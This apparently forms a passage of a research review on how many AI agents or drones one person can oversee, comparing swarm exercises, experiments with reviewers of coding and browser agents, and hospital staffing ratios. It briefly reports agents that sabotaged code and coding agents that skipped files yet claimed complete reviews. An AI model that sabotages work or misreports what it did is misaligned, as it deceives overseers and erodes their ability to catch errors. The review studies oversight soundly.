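The highest share of overload occurred with only 26 vehicles, all simulated. In the next measured shift, the other commander had the same number of vehicles and no overload. With so few shifts, differences between the two people, their tasks and their stress could easily hide any effect of fleet size. In the largest deployment, with 190 vehicles available, the commanders worked together, and the one whose workload the team measured never reached overload.

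Technical trouble and having to deal with individual vehicles seem to have mattered more. The highest reading on 16 November came while the commander was trying to work out which drones were still blocked, and whether those flying back had finished their task or been disabled. The longest spell of overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and the team restarted the system with just 30 simulated vehicles. One commander said in the debriefing that the work became overwhelming when the software selected vehicles unreliably and commanders had to select each one by hand. On one such occasion, real and simulated drones were mixed together, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the spotters.

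The estimates are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a model of one person supervising one drone. That average could hide peaks in the workload for vision, probably the most heavily used sense. The noise meter kept failing, and they replaced its missing readings with random values from a plausible range. However, stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort, and the commanders usually rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did. The true share of time in overload could therefore be higher or lower than 3%.

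Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", because the commanders completed their missions. Those results are good evidence that one trained person can direct a large group of robots towards a shared goal, but much weaker evidence that the person can catch a particular robot's failure. The study measured workload, not the share of failures the commanders noticed, and a swarm can lose many members and still succeed. The cheapest drones cost about $750, and the scenario was designed to disable large numbers of vehicles.

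One incident shows that a commander can be nominally in charge of more than a hundred vehicles without being able to supervise them. On the windy afternoon of 17 November, some older drones began to fall almost as soon as they had launched. The commander's display was not receiving the vehicles' positions, and the commander could not send orders until the link was working again. Team members urged a recall, but the commander could not begin one until about six minutes after launch.

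### When the number of vehicles changes

The number of vehicles at Fort Campbell rose and fell within a shift, as the number of AI agents at work does within a day. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes in themselves affect workload. Its 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours crossing a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. In one experiment, 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones per clip, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. In the other, 18 people saw between 8 and 24, with changes of up to 16.

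When the number rose slightly, participants tended to report a workload equal to or lower than when it had already been at that level. When it fell slightly, they tended to report an equal or higher workload, as if some of the earlier strain remained. These small changes had little effect on accuracy. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but participants became less accurate after increases and slightly more accurate after decreases.

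Hunt and colleagues take the faded differences as a sign that a large change shocks people into a mental reset. The evidence for this is thin. They had predicted that workload would move further from its baseline after larger jumps, but it moved less. They describe the results of the first experiment as modest, and they report standard errors but no significance tests. The loss of accuracy after large jumps seems more useful to anyone who starts agents in batches, though Hunt and colleagues had not set out to test it. They also note that software could detect a missing drone, and that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

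### Why the results range from two vehicles to a hundred

Studies of different vehicles have found very different operator capacities. The table includes the studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, the OFFSET exercise, and *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* (Scholtz, 2004). The last of these used data from semi-autonomous ground vehicles in arid and wooded terrain.

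| Vehicles | Number per person | The person's main task |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones | 1, or 2 with reliable automation | Navigation and camera work |
| Ground vehicles | 2 | Supervising driving off-road |
| Combat drones | About 5 | Managing attacks on air defences |
| Search munitions | Up to 8 | Setting goals that the munitions divide among themselves |
| Tomahawk missiles | Up to 12 | Reassigning targets |
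| OFFSET swarm | About 100 | Choosing tactics for groups |

These numbers measure different things. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that the studies differ in what they count as control and in how much of the work they automate. The figure for search munitions also assumes abilities that such weapons did not yet have. The studies still show a clear general pattern in which people handle more vehicles when they make fewer decisions about each one.

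An operator's workload depends most directly on the number of commands they have to give. If each vehicle needs its own instructions, the work grows at least as fast as the fleet. If one command covers a group, adding a vehicle to it adds almost no work until something goes wrong with that vehicle. The OFFSET commanders used both methods and found selecting vehicles individually tedious and prone to error.

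*Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, a paper on the control of robot swarms, describes a classification by the researcher Michael Lewis. The effort of managing robots grows in proportion to their number if they work independently, but faster than that if a human must coordinate them. Five robots form 10 pairs that could get in each other's way, and ten robots form 45.

ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report by a university research alliance for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses the same distinction. In one case, a supervisor watches up to 100 delivery drones on separate trips. In another, a supervisor watches up to 11 drones that work together to set controlled fires along a ridge. The researchers chose both numbers for computer models of a supervisor's performance, and neither is a measured human limit. They dropped a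 planned simulation with human participants to expand the modelling.

ASSURE also reviewed about 100 papers on people who supervise several drones, and found large gaps. The experiments used groups of 2 to 20 vehicles. None was a field study with vehicles flying realistic missions, and most participants had no aviation experience. The most common measures were participants' own ratings of workload, trust and awareness. Many studies also measured accuracy, but very few recorded collisions, lost aircraft or airspace violations. The literature therefore contains a good deal of evidence about when operators feel busy or respond slowly, but little about how the number of vehicles affects the accident rate.

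The last reason for the wide range is how much harm a missed failure does. Researchers who accept some losses will report a higher capacity than those who require the operator to catch every error. Automation can make that harm hard to see. In one study that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe, software proposed plans for four, six or eight combat drones and the operator could approve or reject them. Because the proposals were usually right, operators grew used to accepting them, and at higher levels of automation they attacked more objects that were not targets. The designers settled on four drones. During the Iraq war, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decisions. Confusing displays and poor training made that harder, and the system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

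Some of the conditions that made a hundred vehicles manageable also apply to AI agents. An overseer can give one instruction to many identical agents, and an insurer's agents can each handle a separate claim. If software can check the results and the company can undo mistakes cheaply, losing a few agents' work may matter as little as losing a few cheap drones. Agents that search documents or test alternative designs in an isolated environment often fit this description.

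Other agents are closer to the bottom of the range. Approval requests usually concern one agent and one action, so a person has to understand each case separately. Coding agents that change the same program can undo one another's work, so someone must coordinate them. A single wrong payment or deleted database can cost more than all the other agents save.

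## Experiments with people who oversee AI software agents

Experiments published in 2026 tested people who checked or approved the work of software agents, usually one agent at a time. Even then, people missed many errors and were often sure that they had not.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and records its plan, actions and screenshots in a trace. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser at any time.

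One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another task, ordering a pizza, failed in one of nine attempts. In that attempt, the trace listed three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed the trace.

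These failures combine the agent's mistakes with the person's, so they do not isolate how often people miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of 36 people with a coding agent, measures this because the researchers planted the errors. Each participant completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

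Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
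| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest drop-off was between making any check and making one that could reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

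Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A person could finish ten tasks an hour at the faster pace and between five and six at the slower one. A manager who set the agent-to-overseer ratio from the faster reviews would therefore give each person nearly twice as much work as careful checking allows. Participants spent part of the extra time on repairs, but overseers need time for repairs too.

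Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Two teams with the same ratio of agents to overseers could therefore catch very different shares of their agents' errors if their overseers differ in skill.

Warnings do not reliably stop people from accepting an agent's sabotage. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that sabotaged their software, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, and they reported that they had not dwelt on the alerts. This is a severe case of automation bias, and it shows that an escalation can reach a person without getting a real review.

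### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets in handling its failures. Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the two works are not independent.

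They expect the same approval fatigue and loss of skill that Reid and colleagues describe, and they add a feedback loop. If developers treat a tired user's approvals as signs of success and train the agent on them, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would further weaken the next round of oversight.

The coding experiment gives some support to the idea that overseers' attention fades. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct piece of work came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. A single success may have made them relax, although the second group had only six people. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers also suggests that a loss of skill would weaken oversight.

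Other results from the same experiment fit the argument less well. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. They did not check more often in the second half, but their checks revealed more. People who frequently delegated long tasks to AI did no worse than people who rarely did, although a sample of 36 could easily miss a moderate difference.

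The claim that overseers lose skill over the long term remains untested for people who oversee agents, because these experiments lasted a single session. Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other kinds of automation and other uses of AI, such as one that measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. They present the training loop as a possibility. The experiments also did not measure how accuracy changes from one review to the next, a curve Turan had to assume.

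Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and planted errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. The improvement after feedback suggests that planted errors could also help reviewers improve, provided they learn what they missed. These measures take time, however. An overseer who spends one hour in eight working without AI has an eighth less time to oversee agents, so protecting overseers' skills means assigning each of them fewer agents now.

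### What better displays achieve

People may miss errors because agents present their work badly, in which case better summaries would let each person oversee more agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in their other two studies.

The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a specification listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. But participants took almost nine minutes per answer with the specification, compared with six and a half with the others. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so these differences are only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the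 agent's steps looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did worst.

For the third study, the team added the specification to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
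| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Mean time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Mean time when the person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Based on counts derived from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, the new display did not reduce the number of wrong answers that people accepted. Accuracy rose slightly because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. The time saved overall would let an overseer review about 5% more answers, and the time saved on caught errors would allow about 18% more. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The clearest change was that people became more confident in wrong answers.

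The study may understate how much a good display helps. Participants could use the browser to do the task themselves, which probably narrowed the difference between the displays, and many people would not make that effort at work. But the researchers wrote the annotations by hand, and software might produce worse ones.

A different kind of display might direct reviewers to evidence that the agent ignored. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An overseer who saw that evidence immediately could skip most of the log. But the study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't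 show how often the same kind of alert would appear in successful ones. If false alarms were frequent, checking them would use up the attention that the alerts were meant to save.

An agent's own summary is a poor substitute for checking its work. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which coding agents were assigned files to review. The agents skipped some of the files in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they claimed a complete review or did not disclose that they had skipped files.

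Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools are necessary but not enough, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no interface can fix the fatigue of a long session or a reviewer's lack of expertise. The rise in confidence without a fall in accepted errors supports their claim about trust, but the experiments do not test their claim about fatigue and expertise.

### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

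Organisations can also raise the ratio by sending people fewer cases to review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding the minimum review a given agent needs. The team, most of whom work at the AI data company Scale AI, tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the system had to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

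Each agent gives an answer and states how confident it is. Answers at or above a confidence threshold go through, and the rest go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of reviewers

The team chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the test showed, with 95% confidence, that its reliability reached the target.

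Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a person and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. By the formula, about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

This difference changes how many agents a person can oversee. Suppose one overseer has ten agents, each agent finishes two cases an hour, and a review takes five minutes. At this ratio, the oversight load is 0.65 with GPT-5.4 and 0.49 with Sonnet 5. With fourteen agents, the loads are 0.91 and 0.69, so an overseer of GPT-5.4 agents would face long queues, while an overseer of Sonnet 5 agents would still be just below the 70% threshold. A manager could not tell this from the number of agents or their accuracy.

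The exact percentages depend on details of the method. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen had no usable threshold close to the target, so the method used one that sent many more cases to people than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues therefore advise comparing systems across a range of targets.

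The method also assumes that human reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they receive, but nobody measured this rate. Participants in the third browser study judged only 73% to 77% of answers correctly, though they were not clinicians and the tasks were different. If clinicians resolved 77% of cases, Sonnet 5 would still qualify with its chosen threshold, which requires them to resolve at least 68%, but GPT-5.4 would not, because it requires 80.5%.

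A stricter reliability target quickly increases the number of cases people must review. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people, mainly because reliability cannot exceed the reviewers' assumed 90%, but also because the method leaves a five-point safety margin. In this example, raising the required reliability by nine percentage points would more than double the reviews for GPT-5.4 and triple them for Sonnet 5. The number of agents per overseer would have to fall in proportion.

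### Several agents at once

No published experiment appears to have given people different numbers of AI agents to oversee and counted the failures they caught. Such an experiment would provide the most direct evidence on the ratio.

The closest experiment is by Long and colleagues, who built ParallelPilot, a tool that plans which coding tasks can run side by side, summarises what each agent has done and flags agents that need attention. Sixteen developers had up to 20 minutes for six programming tasks with the tool and up to 20 minutes for six others without it.

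With ParallelPilot, the average peak number of agents per developer rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers finished 63% more tasks per minute. The number of developers who completed all six tasks rose from 8 to 14. But developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

The experiment shows that good tools can help people keep more agents busy. It cannot show how the number of agents affects oversight, because the developers chose that number themselves and it rose along with the help they received. They also did not have to review the code or merge it into a shared program. In *Looks Fine to Me*, tasks took much longer when people checked carefully, so these developers might have managed fewer agents if they had been responsible for finding defects.

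Long and colleagues also interviewed 14 developers with more experience of parallel agents. Most ran two to four at a time, most commonly three. They often missed errors and requests for clarification, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Cummings and Mitchell saw the same problem with drone operators.

A proper test would randomly assign people to oversee one, three, six or twelve agents, with the same tasks and planted defects, and record the share of defects they caught. It would need to run long enough for fatigue to appear. Without such a test, researchers have to use queueing models and experiments with vehicles to infer how the number of agents affects missed failures.

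### Why people's own estimates are weak evidence

Asking people how many agents they can handle would be much easier than running experiments. The developers in the ParallelPilot experiment said they would be comfortable supervising 4.0 agents with the tool and 2.6 without it. These answers measure comfort, which the other experiments show is a poor indicator of performance. In the second half of *Looks Fine to Me*, average confidence was 4.2 out of 5 when participants fixed a silent defect and 3.9 when they missed it.

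People misjudge their speed as well as their accuracy. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

METR's follow-up to that trial, reported in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up with newer tools instead of a slowdown. METR considered the new estimates unreliable, partly because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Neither trial measured oversight, but the first showed that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time.

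Self-reports carried some information when they compared the same person's checking across tasks. Sixteen participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the defect. Comparisons between people were uninformative because someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more. An organisation could therefore learn something from a reviewer who reports checking less thoroughly than usual, but not from a survey that asks different people how many agents they can manage.

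## Span of control and supervision ratios in human organisations

Long before AI agents existed, organisations had to decide how many people one supervisor can handle, and some have recorded what happened at different ratios. Companies usually measure the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. Hospitals count patients per nurse and the operations that one anaesthetist covers at once. Researchers can link the hospital records to deaths and complications, so these records come closest to the evidence missing for AI agents.

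### From counting relationships to counting requests for help

The idea of a best span came partly from armies. Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that most people can handle between three and six subordinates. In 1933 V. A. Graicunas, a Lithuanian-American management consultant, offered a mathematical reason for such low numbers. He argued that a manager has to deal with relationships as well as individuals, and for n subordinates he counted:

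- n relationships between the manager and each subordinate;
- n(n − 1) relationships among the subordinates, with each pair counted in both directions;
- n(2^(n−1) − 1) relationships between the manager and every possible group of two or more subordinates, with each group counted once per member.

These add up to:

relationships = n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

The formula gives 100 relationships for five subordinates and 222 for six, so adding one person more than doubles the count. For twelve it gives 24,708, yet many managers cope with twelve subordinates. The formula counts every possible relationship, including those that take up none of the manager's time.

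The formula fails for subordinates who do not interact. Only its first term then applies, so a sixth subordinate adds 20% to the count of relationships instead of 122%. Lyndall Urwick, a British writer on management who popularised the formula, limited his own rule of five or six to subordinates whose work interlocks. An overseer of 12 AI agents that each handle a separate insurance claim has only 12 relationships.

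The economist Luis Garicano counted requests for help instead. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), workers solve the problems they know how to solve and pass the rest up to a manager. If each worker meets one problem per unit of time, the manager's span is:

span = 1 ÷ (share of problems passed up × manager's time per problem)

Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and refers one in ten to the manager, who spends half an hour on each referral. Each worker then needs three minutes of the manager's time an hour, so the span is 20. If workers refer one problem in five, the span is 10. This calculation uses the load formula for a single overseer, with the load set to 1.

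In Garicano's model, a company also decides how much its workers should know, which the load formula leaves out. Training reduces requests for help but costs money. When getting help takes less time, perhaps because a phone call replaces a walk across the site, a company can save money by employing less knowledgeable workers who ask more often. Their extra questions use up part of the time saved.

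The model also assumes that workers recognise the problems they cannot solve. A worker who confidently gives a wrong answer does not refer the problem to a manager, and so appears to need no management. Similarly, an AI agent that fails silently adds nothing to the calculated oversight load.

### What recent models predict about AI and spans

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) adds AI errors to a model of this kind. Experts spend some of their time on questions that the AI cannot answer and some on correcting its mistakes. More reliable AI reduces the corrections, which widens an expert's span. But it also makes less knowledgeable workers good enough to employ, and they rely on the AI for more tasks that an expert has to validate. Early improvements in AI can therefore narrow an expert's span before later ones widen it, so a company that extrapolated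 from the early trend would get the direction wrong.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) predicts that spans of control will widen because AI will remove layers of management. For a fixed number of front-line workers, fewer layers require wider spans. A company with 1,000 front-line workers and three levels of supervision has an average span of 10, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. With two levels, it needs an average span of about 32. The calculation does not show whether managers can supervise 32 people well.

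Spans may also stop widening. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), AI takes over routine coordination, but each subordinate still needs some of the manager's time for decisions and review. For example, a manager with 40 hours a week could supervise 10 subordinates if each needed three hours of coordination and one hour of decisions. If AI did all the coordination, the span would rise to 40, and further improvements in coordination could not raise it.

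For overseers of AI agents, that last hour corresponds to the review time that no tool removes. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* proposes comparing similar workflows before and after automation to measure whether such time persists as routine work disappears. It also warns that companies tend to give harder work to more skilled supervisors, which can hide the true limit. Forecasters would need this measurement to know whether a rising ratio will level off.

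### Airline supervisors and the growth of managers' spans

Few studies connect a manager's span of control to results. In *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (2001), Jody Hoffer Gittell studied the teams that prepare aircraft for departure. Small spans improved performance because supervisors with fewer subordinates got them to coordinate better. Interviews and observation suggested that these supervisors did this by working alongside their staff and giving them intensive coaching and feedback.

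A later presentation, *Relational Coordination as a Framework for Performance Improvement and Positive Change*, describes the research as covering nine sites at Southwest, American, Continental and United over 12 months. The research measured quality and efficiency and adjusted for differences in the airlines' products. According to *Engaging co-workers in relational leadership*, supervisors at American had little contact with individual workers and few chances to watch them work, so they relied on arm's-length performance measures. Southwest had much narrower spans.

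Nine sites are too few to separate the effect of span from everything else that distinguished Southwest from its competitors. The mechanism may also transfer poorly to AI oversight. The supervisors Gittell studied improved the work by coaching people one at a time, whereas an overseer can correct the instructions for a hundred identical agents at once. The arm's-length supervision at American is a closer parallel, because an overseer with too many agents also watches summary figures instead of the work.

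Companies have moved towards wider spans of control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, reports that the average American manager has 12 direct reports, nearly double the number in 2013, when Gallup began tracking it. A new applied AI engineering division at Meta has 50 employees per manager, about twice what companies once considered the maximum. In a Gartner survey, 75% of human resources leaders said managers were already overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities.

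Lichtenberg presents AI as both a cause of the change and a justification for it. But the comparison begins almost a decade before ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to explain all of the change. An average can also rise because a few managers get very large teams while most teams stay the same size.

These figures show that companies will widen spans before anyone has established that doing so is safe. The figures are a poor guide to how many agents a person can oversee, because a manager with 12 experienced employees does not usually check each piece of their work.

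### Anaesthetists who cover several operations

In many American hospitals, one anaesthetist covers several operations at once, while a nurse anaesthetist or trainee stays with each patient. This resembles overseeing AI agents more closely than ordinary management does, because the anaesthetist has to notice which room needs attention and get there in time, and a patient can die if a problem is missed.

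In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), Michael Burns and colleagues analysed major inpatient operations, excluding heart surgery, at 23 hospitals between January 2010 and October 2017. They used anaesthetists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each one was covering during a given patient's surgery. This measures the ratio as an overseer experiences it, since it counts only work in progress and people on duty.

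Matching patients on their own characteristics and those of the operation and hospital left 578,815 people. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication, including heart, breathing and bleeding problems.

| Operations covered | Patients | Death or major complication | Adjusted odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | baseline |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 4% higher |
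| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 15% higher |

Another 48,555 patients had an anaesthetist who covered only their operation. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase in harm at the highest ratio is 9% to 21%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. In absolute terms, the rise from 5.06% to 5.75% is about one more patient harmed in every 145. The second step in the table adds more than twice as much harm as the first, roughly as queueing theory predicts when a person gets busier.

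Matching adjusts only for differences that hospitals record. Schedulers probably give the easiest patients to anaesthetists who have four rooms, and if the records do not fully capture this, the true effect is larger than 15%. Other unrecorded differences could make it smaller. When anaesthetists are stretched, the surgeons and recovery ward may be too, and the staff who stay in the rooms may be less experienced. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledged in University of Michigan Health's *Surgery risks go up depending upon anesthesiologists workload* that others need to replicate the findings.

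Surgeons provide a contrasting case. *Association of overlapping surgery with perioperative outcomes* covers 66,430 operations, of which 8,224 overlapped with another operation by the same surgeon. After adjustment, 1.9% of patients in overlapping operations died in hospital and 12.8% had complications, compared with 1.6% and 11.8% of other patients. Neither difference was statistically significant, although one subgroup of patients did significantly worse when operations overlapped. The clearest effect was that overlapping operations took 30 minutes longer on average.

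Sharing a surgeon may therefore delay patients more than it endangers them, since the surgeon can often choose when to leave and the team can wait. A patient who stops breathing cannot wait for an anaesthetist. Overseeing AI agents is closer to the surgeon's case if the agents stop until a person answers, and closer to the anaesthetist's if they carry on without an answer.

### Patients per nurse

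*Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) is the most influential study of a staffing ratio. It combined a survey of 10,184 nurses with records of 232,342 surgical patients at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. The researchers asked the nurses how many patients they had looked after on their last shift and averaged the answers for each hospital. Most hospitals averaged between four and eight patients per nurse.

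Of the surgical patients, 4,535 (2%) died within 30 days. The study also measured "failure to rescue", meaning death after a complication. Aiken and colleagues describe nurses as a round-the-clock surveillance system for detecting deterioration early, so failure to rescue is a fair equivalent of an overseer not stopping a failure in time. The table shows how much the odds of each outcome rose with each additional patient per nurse.

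| Adjusted for | Death | Failure to rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 11% |
| Patients' characteristics | 9% | 9% |
| Patients' and hospitals' characteristics | 7% | 7% |

The analysis adjusted for 133 patient variables, including age, type of surgery and existing illnesses, and for hospital size, teaching status and advanced technology. Together these adjustments halved the association between the ratio and death, so half of the original association reflected differences in patients and hospitals. Better data on either might reduce the association further.

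Using the adjusted figure, Aiken and colleagues estimated that having eight patients per nurse instead of four in every hospital would lead to five more deaths per 1,000 patients. Each additional patient per nurse raised the odds of burnout by 23%. High ratios could therefore also cause harm later, because exhausted staff leave. Among nurses who were both burned out and dissatisfied, 43% intended to quit within a year, compared with 11% of those who were neither.

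Aiken and colleagues tested for a threshold above which each extra patient per nurse did more harm and found no sign of one, although queueing theory suggests there should be one. Hospital averages may hide the pattern because they combine quiet shifts with overwhelmed ones, and only 14 of the 168 hospitals averaged about eight or more patients per nurse.

English data show a less even pattern. *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality* (Griffiths et al., 2016) compared 31 hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. Among non-surgical patients, mortality was 11% lower in trusts with six or fewer patients per nurse than in trusts with ten or more. In trusts between those levels it was only 4% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Among surgical patients, mortality was also an estimated 11% lower in trusts with six or fewer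 patients per nurse, but that difference could also be due to chance.

Trusts with fewer doctors also had higher mortality. The estimated effect of a nurse ratio may therefore include some of the effect of other shortages. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023) warn in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England* that studies of a single staff group might overestimate its effect for this reason. A study of AI agents would have the same problem if companies with many overseers also had better monitoring software.

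### What happened when governments limited the ratio

Comparisons between hospitals cannot show whether changing the ratio of nurses to patients changes patient outcomes. Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes*, explain that such comparisons could overstate the benefit of nurses, because hospitals with more nurses may also have better equipment and management. They could also understate it, because hospitals give more nurses to the sickest patients. Aiken and colleagues also raise the possibility that poor outcomes drive nurses away and so cause low staffing.

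A law that forces some hospitals to change their ratios gives better evidence. California introduced limits in 2004, with a maximum of five patients per nurse on general medical and surgical wards. Cook and colleagues compared hospitals that had to add nurses with hospitals that already complied, before the limits (2000–2002) and after (2005–2006). In the 53 hospitals that had averaged more than six patients per nurse, the ratio fell sharply. Failure to rescue declined in these hospitals, but also in those the law hardly affected. They found no evidence that the limits had made patients safer.

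The law may have had a benefit that the study missed. The staffing figures included hours that nurses spent on administration and training, and nursing unions had warned that hospitals might cut other staff and give their tasks to nurses. In that case, each nurse would have had fewer patients but not necessarily more time for each one. A company could similarly comply with a limit on AI agents per overseer by giving more people the title of overseer on top of their existing work.

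Queensland, Australia, had a better result. It introduced minimum nurse staffing in selected hospitals in 2016. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others before the change and two years after it. The data covered 231,902 patients before and 257,253 after. The adjusted odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals subject to the ratios and rose by 7% in the others, though the rise was not statistically significant.

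McHugh and colleagues also estimated that one patient fewer per nurse reduced the odds of death by 7%, almost the same effect as in Pennsylvania. The confidence interval runs from 1% to 14%, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had reliable staffing data. The government chose the hospitals, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. At 7% per patient, the gap that opened between the groups would require a change of two or three patients per nurse rather than one, so something besides staffing may have improved as well.

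The evidence from California and Queensland leaves the size of the causal effect uncertain, and perhaps its existence in some settings. The ratio could still be useful as a warning. If a high patient-to-nurse ratio mostly indicates a hospital that is short of resources in general, it predicts harm even though adding nurses alone would do little to reduce it. Similarly, an insurer might find that its worst errors happen when each overseer has 20 AI agents, and then find that hiring more overseers does not help because the cause is a rushed deployment.

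### Where people and AI agents differ

None of these numbers gives a safe ratio for AI agents. Nurses do most of the work for their patients as well as watching over them, so a higher ratio reduces both care and surveillance, whereas an overseer's agents do their own work. An anaesthetist supervising several rooms is a closer comparison, but each room has a trained clinician who watches the patient continuously and calls for help. An overseer who covers four agents without such a person in between relies on the agents themselves to call for help.

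Employees usually know when a task is beyond their ability, and most have reasons to say so. A nurse who conceals a mistake, for example, can lose the licence to practise. An AI agent has no career or licence at risk, and the experiments with software agents showed that coding agents often fail to mention that they have skipped part of a task. A manager shares responsibility with 12 employees, but an overseer of 12 agents bears all of it and therefore needs more time to check each agent than the manager needs to check each employee.

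Employees also learn, so a manager can spend many hours on a new employee and few on the same person two years later. A wide span may therefore be safe for an experienced team. An agent may keep notes from earlier work, but when its developer replaces the underlying model, the overseer has to relearn where it fails.

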